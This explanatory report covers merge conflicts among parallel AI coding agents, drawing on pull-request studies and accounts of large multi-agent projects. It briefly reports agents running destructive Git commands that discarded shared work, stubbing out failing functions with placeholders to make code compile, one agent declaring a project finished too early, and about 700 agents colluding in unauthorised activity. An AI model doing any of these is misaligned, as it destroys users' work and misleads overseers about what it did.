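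Very small changes were less likely to conflict than larger ones. Ogenrwot and Businge sorted the pull requests into ten groups by the number of lines added and deleted. In a group with a median of 2 lines, about 10% conflicted. The rate was nearly 30% at 25 lines and 32% to 33% between 46 and 185 lines, then fell slightly for the largest changes. Splitting a 185-line change into several 25-line changes would therefore barely reduce each one's chance of conflicting, and would leave more changes to merge.

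### Pull requests open at the same time

A conflict with the main branch may involve edits by people, but *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) examines conflicts between agents. It uses the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev from repositories with at least 100 stars. Of these, 26,691 (79.4%) were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same repository. Overlap occurred in only 40.2% of the 2,807 repositories, and ten repositories accounted for 91.4% of overlapping pairs.

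To keep those ten from dominating the results, the researchers tested one pair from each repository in their sample. They found the latest version of the code that the two branches shared and had Git merge the branches from there. Git keeps a change if only one branch has altered that passage since the shared version, and reports a conflict if both have altered it differently. The test worked for 716 of the 747 pairs.

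Merge conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs of pull requests from the same agent (119 of 601) and 41.7% of pairs from different agents (48 of 115). "Same agent" means the same product, such as Codex, so the two pull requests may have come from separate sessions started by different people.

Earlier work by Subramanian, Xu and Karthik seemed to suggest that mixing agents doubles the number of conflicts, but they later found weaker evidence for this. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) compares same-agent and different-agent pairs within 60 repositories. Same-agent pairs conflicted in 28.3% of these repositories and different-agent pairs in 43.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). The researchers no longer claim that using different agents causes conflicts. A supervisor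 who mixes agents to avoid shared mistakes can't conclude much from these figures.

Xu and colleagues found that 84.4% of the conflicting files were source files and only 3.9% were lists of the packages a project uses, which many developers would expect to conflict often. About 58% of the conflicts were different edits to the same part of a file. In another 27%, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted or moved, and in 15%, both had created a file with the same name but different contents. The supervisor may need to think harder to decide whether a file should exist than to combine two edits.

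### Conflicts between agents that edited different files

In nearly half of the conflicting pairs (79 of 167), the two agents had not edited any of the same files. Subramanian and colleagues explain that such conflicts can come from the branches' history.

Suppose agent A starts work on Monday and edits `orders.py`. On Tuesday, a developer changes the same lines of `orders.py` in the main branch. Agent B starts on Wednesday from the updated code and edits only `login.py`. Because B's branch contains the developer's change, merging it with A's branch causes a conflict in `orders.py`, even though B did nothing to interfere with A.

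To check this explanation, the researchers tried to apply both agents' edits to the same starting version. This worked for 48 of the 79 pairs, all of which merged without a conflict. They couldn't test the other 31, mostly because the edits didn't fit the older code. They also couldn't determine how many of the pull requests already conflicted with the main branch. If we count only the pairs in which both agents edited a common file, the conflict rate for the whole sample falls from 23% to 12%.

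A supervisor would still need to address some of these conflicts, but the remedy is different. Agent A needs to update its branch from the main branch, and would need to even if agent B didn't exist. Frequent updates could therefore prevent some conflicts that look like interference between agents.

Among 577,045 pairs of overlapping pull requests, only 7.4% had an edited file in common, and about a third of those shared only files such as documentation and configuration. Subramanian and colleagues replayed pairs that shared source files and in which maintainers had merged both pull requests. Of these, 21.1% conflicted.

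The researchers simulated different schedules for 19,397 pull requests in 97 repositories. Running the pull requests one at a time removed every file overlap but made the work take 167% longer in the median repository. A scheduler that knew in advance which pull requests would share files added 33% to the time. A more realistic scheduler, which had to predict the overlaps from information available at the start, removed 92% of them and added 65%.

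### Duplicate pull requests

Agents can also waste effort by doing the same task twice. Ehsani and colleagues read 600 rejected agent pull requests and classified 142 of them (24%) as duplicates, meaning maintainers referred to another pull request with the same change. Thirty-eight of the 600 were no longer accessible, and duplicates made up 25% of the rest.

Some of these duplicate pull requests may come from agents that independently chose or received the same task, but duplicates can also arise in other ways. In one example, a maintainer closed a pull request because a newer one combined its change with others. In other cases, a developer might have asked for several attempts and kept the best, or a person may have written the competing version.

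Other researchers found fewer duplicates, and no sign that agents produce more of them than people do. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) examined 109 rejected pull requests from each of the five agents and 109 from human developers. The project had chosen another solution in 9.2% of the agent cases and 15.6% of the human ones. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* puts the figure at 12.0% for Claude Code.

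The human figure in Nakashima and colleagues' sample represents only 17 pull requests, and most rejections in both groups had no stated reason (69% for agents and 62% for people). Among rejections with a known reason, the share due to duplicated work rises to about 30% for agents and 41% for people. These numbers are too small to show that agents duplicate less work than people, but they do not support the idea that duplication is unique to agents.

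Merge checks would miss many duplicates. Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 pairs of agent pull requests with nearly identical titles, and 80% of them had no edited file in common. Similar titles don't prove that the tasks were the same. But if two agents each added the same validation rule in different places, both changes might merge cleanly and leave the supervisor with two copies to maintain.

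### Conflicts between human developers

The most detailed comparison with human developers comes from Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2013), in *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks*. They repeated about 3,600 merges from the histories of nine open-source projects, and 16% had textual conflicts. The rate ranged from 6% for jQuery, which had only 18 merges, to 42% for the game server MaNGOS. They also found conflicts at 19% of the earlier points at which developers could have combined their work. Ogenrwot and Businge cite a larger study of 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work.

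Conflict rates among human developers can be much higher when branches stay apart for a long time. *Can Program Synthesis be Used to Learn Merge Conflict Resolutions?* (2021) studied a fork (a separately developed copy of a project) that regularly merged in changes from the original. On average, 80.4% of these merges had a conflict.

Microsoft's *ConE* (2021) looks for pull requests that overlap substantially and is designed to avoid false alarms. It assessed 26,000 pull requests and made 775 recommendations, about 3 per 100. Developers rated over 70% of the recommendations as useful. The low recommendation rate suggests that most pull requests in a busy company repository don't need a warning, but it is not a conflict rate, because the tool is designed to ignore many small overlaps.

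The 16% for people and the 28% for agents aren't comparable, because Brun and colleagues counted merges that developers completed, while Ogenrwot and Businge counted pull requests that nobody had merged. The 19.8% for same-agent pairs isn't comparable either, because in most of those pairs nobody had tried to merge the two branches directly. A fair comparison would put human and agent pull requests from the same repositories through the same test, which Ogenrwot and Businge plan to do.

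Brun and colleagues also found that textual checks can miss many problems. In three of the projects, they built the merged code and ran its tests. Of the 399 merges with problems, 266 had textual conflicts, and the other 133 merged cleanly but then failed to build or pass the tests. In Perl, 8% of merges had textual conflicts and another 28% failed tests. Some of those failures may have come from a branch that was already broken, so they may not all be semantic conflicts, but the existing tests would also have missed some real ones.

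### Why the rates differ

Each rate answers a slightly different question, as the table shows.

| Source | What Git had to merge | Textual conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ogenrwot and Businge | An unmerged agent pull request and its target branch | 28% |
| Xu and colleagues | Two pull requests from the same agent, open at the same time | 20% |
| Xu and colleagues | Two pull requests from different agents, open at the same time | 42% |
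| Subramanian and colleagues | Two merged agent pull requests that edited a common source file | 21% |
| Brun and colleagues | Human branches that developers later combined | 16% |
| *Can Program Synthesis be Used to Learn Merge Conflict Resolutions?* | A fork and the original project | 80% |

Older branches are more likely to conflict because the main branch keeps changing. An abandoned pull request has had months to become outdated, while a developer who plans to merge tomorrow has a reason to keep the branch up to date. Conflict rates also depend on which changes are sampled. People have already repaired most conflicts in merged work, such as the Django changes that Xia and colleagues used, while ParallACT's contradictory tasks are designed to conflict.

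How researchers count pairs can make an even larger difference. Xu and colleagues counted one pair per repository, so a small project counted as much as a huge one. Across all overlapping pairs, about 4.9% share a source file, and if 21.1% of those conflict, the overall conflict rate is only about 1%. This estimate is far below 20%, although it leaves out conflicts that come from branch history and mainly describes the few repositories that supply most of the pairs.

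This is a big difference for a supervisor. In the earlier example of clashing pairs, a rate of 20% an hour limited the supervisor to five agents, while a rate of 1% an hour would raise the limit to nine. But neither repository figure is an hourly rate, because two pull requests may be open together for a few minutes or several weeks.

### Supervisor time and private work

None of these datasets records how long a person spent on a conflict. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that conflicts tire maintainers and waste computing time. The number of conflicting lines isn't a good measure of time spent, since a supervisor might resolve a 500-line conflict in seconds by discarding one version, or spend an hour on three lines that reflect incompatible designs.

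Many conflicts appear to have a simple solution. Subramanian and colleagues compared 1,469 conflicting passages with the code that developers eventually kept. In 76% of cases, the final code matched the earlier version, the later version or both versions combined. The supervisor still has to work out which of these is right, and this may take longer than making the edit.

Public data also omit conflicts that agents or people resolve before they open a pull request. A supervisor might run five agents in separate worktrees, merge their branches locally and submit the result as one pull request. The public record would contain no overlap and perhaps no conflict, even if the supervisor had spent hours reconciling the agents' work.

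The data also don't show how often conflicts occur when one person runs a group of agents in a private repository. Conflicts should be less frequent because that person knows all the tickets and can keep them from overlapping, but the agents may all be working on parts of one feature, which should make conflicts more likely. Public pull requests mix such groups with agents run by unrelated people, so it isn't clear whether the private rate would be higher or lower.

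Supervisors can measure textual conflicts between their own agents' branches. In Subramanian and colleagues' tests, a trial merge took a median of 0.02 seconds on a local computer, so checking all 45 pairs among ten branches would typically take about a second. By running this check every hour and recording how long each conflict took to resolve, supervisors would soon have better estimates for their own work than a public dataset can provide.

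## Reports from teams that ran many agents at once

In 2026, three engineers each described running many agents on a single project. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how agents wrote a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how agents at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built a web browser. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* describes how he used agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The table's figure for the number of agents that worked on the browser comes from Willison's interview with Lin, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026).

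| | Carlini | Lin | Sumner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agents at once | 16 | About 2,000 | About 64 |
| Length of the run | Two weeks | About a week | 11 days |
| Lines of code | 100,000 | Over 1 million | About 1 million |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Trillions of tokens, no price given | About $165,000 |

All three work for companies that sell coding agents (Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025), and they chose which projects to publish. None of the projects had a control group. Their accounts are therefore better evidence of what went wrong than of how well the remedies worked, since a company has little reason to invent problems with its own product.

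### Sixteen agents and one bug

Carlini gave each agent its own container and its own copy of the repository. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, Git made the second choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy and sent the result to the shared repository. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents resolved them without his help.

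This worked as long as there were plenty of separate tasks. At first, each agent took a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source project, such as SQLite. The next goal, compiling the Linux kernel, was one huge task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the other agents' changes. Carlini says that having 16 agents didn't help, because each was stuck on the same problem.

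The agents' failures were correlated at first because they all came from one fault in the shared compiler. The agents then interfered with each other when they all repaired the fault and their repairs collided. Running them in separate containers prevented neither problem. Using different models probably wouldn't have helped either, because those agents would have run into the same fault. Carlini doesn't explain why claiming tasks failed to prevent the collisions, but an agent that left the bug to another may have had nothing else to work on.

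His solution was a script that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established C compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files compiled with the agents' compiler. If it failed, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again, until it had narrowed down the source of the failure.

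Suppose ten of the kernel's files trigger bugs in the agents' compiler, and in each agent's build every file has a 10% chance of going to that compiler instead of GCC. Each agent then gets one bad file on average, and two agents share a bad file only about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Without GCC, every agent would get all ten bad files and stop at the same one.

Some pairs of files still worked separately but failed together, and finding these required a further search. The method also requires a program that already does the job, which few projects have.

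Near the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic tests to stop agents from submitting changes that broke existing code, but the problem continued as he tried to fix the compiler's last limitations. It isn't clear how much of this came from running agents in parallel, since a single agent can also break its own earlier work.

### Locks, planners and workers at Cursor

Cursor's agents also tried to fix the same errors at the same time. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes an early rule that the code had to be completely correct before every commit (a saved set of changes). One typo or changed function could hold up the whole system. Agents abandoned their own tasks to fix it, and many got in each other's way.

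Cursor responded by allowing small errors in the shared code, so that agents could keep working and leave each error for another agent to fix. Lin reports that the error rate stayed low and steady, though he gives no figure. He suggests that an agent should regularly copy the code and repair the copy before release. Carlini had instead tightened his checks, but he had 16 agents, and a rule that makes every agent wait delays more work when there are hundreds.

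An earlier arrangement had failed because agents spent too much time waiting. The agents all had the same role and recorded what they were doing in a shared file. To claim a task, an agent had to lock the file, which was meant to keep the others from changing it until the agent released the lock. Agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and some changed the file without locking it. According to Lin, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. They were waiting for each other, so a more attentive supervisor would not have made them much faster.

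Cursor then let agents read the file freely, but rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since that agent last read it, much as Liu and colleagues' STORM does with code. This worked better than locks, but with no agent in charge, the agents all made small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts of the project.

For this reason, Cursor separated planning from execution. In the final version, planners study the code and create tasks, and they can pass part of the project to a sub-planner. Each worker does one task in its own copy of the repository without communicating with other workers, then reports its results and any concerns to the planner that requested the task. In one of several earlier versions, progress depended on the slowest worker. In another, a single agent had so many duties that it sometimes did the work itself instead of delegating, or announced too early that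 the project was finished.

Lin told Willison that most commits had no merge conflict and attributed this to how the system divided the work. That fits the ParallACT experiment, in which runs succeeded more often when one agent owned the contested code. But Cursor also changed its models and instructions, so the separation of roles may account for only part of the improvement. Commits that merge cleanly can also still have semantic conflicts, and Cursor had decided to tolerate some broken code.

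For a while, Cursor had an "integrator" agent that checked the workers' changes and handled conflicts between them. With hundreds of workers, it became a bottleneck, and Cursor removed it. A person reviewing every change would have the same problem. At the peak rate Lin reports, about 1,000 commits an hour, a reviewer would have 3.6 seconds for each commit.

The agents also worked from the same instructions, some of which were too vague. They were told to implement the official browser specifications, and they spent time on features that hardly anyone uses. They also relied on existing libraries for parts that Cursor had wanted them to write. The instructions for a later run listed forbidden libraries, and Lin says that this corrected the problem.

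### How one engineer divided the Bun rewrite

Sumner's agents shared one folder and began to clash about two minutes after he asked Claude to translate all 1,448 Zig files. One agent ran a Git command that sets aside uncommitted changes, and another ran the command that restores them. An agent also ran a command that permanently discards them. In a shared folder, these commands can affect every agent's files.

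Giving each agent its own worktree would have filled the disk, so Sumner had Claude change the agents' instructions to ban slow commands, such as compiling the program, and every Git command except committing a specific file. The agents stopped clashing but worked too slowly, so he set up four worktrees with 16 agents in each.

The agents in a worktree still had to stay out of each other's files, and the structure of the existing code made this easier. Sumner divided the translation by file. The first attempt to compile the result produced about 16,000 errors, which he divided by crate, a separately compiled part of a Rust program. At the start of this second stage, the workflow ran the compiler's checks once and saved the errors to a file. Agents could then take different errors from the list, whereas Carlini's agents had all run into the same one. Sumner later divided the failing tests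 by folder.

Many of the agents misunderstood the same instruction at once. When asked to get all the crates to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify other workarounds. Sumner added a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. As in the earlier example of a shared event, one correction was enough for all the agents, though the problem took a few hours to stop.

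The agents also shared a machine, and separate worktrees on one machine still use the same disk. A single slow file search could freeze the disk for minutes, because Sumner had forgotten to pay for a faster one. Some of Bun's tests start thousands of processes or write gigabytes of data, so he limited how much memory and processing power they could use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. The disk also became a bottleneck at Cursor when hundreds of agents compiled code at once.

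Two reviewers checked each agent's code before another agent applied their corrections. The reviewers were also Claude, but they saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning, and were told to look for faults. They caught some serious bugs, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

The finished program passed all of Bun's tests, but it contained 19 known regressions (features that the rewrite broke), which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line both checked a condition and updated a list of files. In Zig, this line always ran, but Rust leaves such checks out of the released program, so the list was no longer updated. The agents that wrote and reviewed the code may have missed these faults because they ran on the same model. But the tests missed them too, and no other company's model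 reviewed the code for comparison.

### Where the engineers' time went

Sumner spent about three hours discussing the translation rules with Claude before any agent wrote code, and he monitored the work for most of the 11 days. When he found a problem, he usually told Claude to change the workflow instead of correcting the code himself. One change could affect dozens of agents, so adding agents didn't have to mean more work for him.

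While his 64 agents were fixing compiler errors, 16 wrote fixes, 32 reviewed them and 16 applied the reviewers' corrections, so it would be misleading to call his fan-out 64. He ran at most four workflows at a time, and even these seem to have taken up most of his working day.

The browser project is even harder to express as a fan-out. Once a run had started, people could stop it but not steer it. With a week of neglect time and no interaction time, the formula would give an infinite fan-out, but this leaves out the work Cursor's staff did between runs, when they studied the logs and redesigned the harness. Carlini also says that most of his effort went into the tests and the agents' environment. Neither he nor Lin recorded how many hours this work took, and Sumner gives a figure only for his preparation.

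The results also differ in quality. Sumner's version of Bun now runs inside Claude Code. The browser couldn't yet run JavaScript when Lin demonstrated it to Willison, and Cursor never intended it for real use. A supervisor who must deliver finished software may need to spend much more time checking the work than Cursor did.

### When the provider fails

An outage can stop agents that share only a model provider, however well a supervisor divides the work. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic's chat site, Claude Code and API all began to return errors at 14:00 UTC, according to Claude Status' *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026). Anthropic had these errors under control by 14:36, but a second fault kept many people from signing in or starting new Claude Code sessions until 14:59. Some requests succeeded on a second try, so the outage didn't necessarily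 stop every agent. Claude Status also warned that some messages sent during that hour might not have been saved.

Suppose ten agents stopped at 14:00 and couldn't continue until 14:59. If they resumed automatically, each would lose 59 minutes. If the supervisor instead had to restart them one at a time, spending 6 minutes on each to find out what was missing and get it running, the last agent would not resume until 15:59.

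An outage can do more harm when nobody is watching the agents. During an August outage, a user quoted in Hindustan Times' *Claude down?* predicted that people who had left agents running overnight would find their work undone in the morning.

If five of the ten agents had used another company's model and harness, they could probably have kept working, and the supervisor could have moved an urgent ticket to one of them. Switching to another Claude model is less reliable protection. The outage tracker Pingoru lists an incident on 22 September in which Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 had errors at the same time. The harness can also fail. IBTimes UK's *Another Claude Outage Hits Anthropic* (2026) attributes an outage on 2 June to a bug in Claude Code's system for running sub-agents.

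A second provider would not have restored any lost messages, and a replacement agent would have had to work out from the files how much the first one had done. A second provider also would not have helped with the kernel bug or Bun's overloaded disk.

Using two providers also increases the share of time when at least some agents are stopped. If each provider is down 1% of the time and their outages are independent, at least one is down about 2% of the time, but both are down only 0.01% of the time. The outages may not be independent, though, because people who switch when one service fails could overload the other.

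Agents can also become dependent by contacting each other. Axios reported in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) that, in an incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work independently exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the same unauthorised activity. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.
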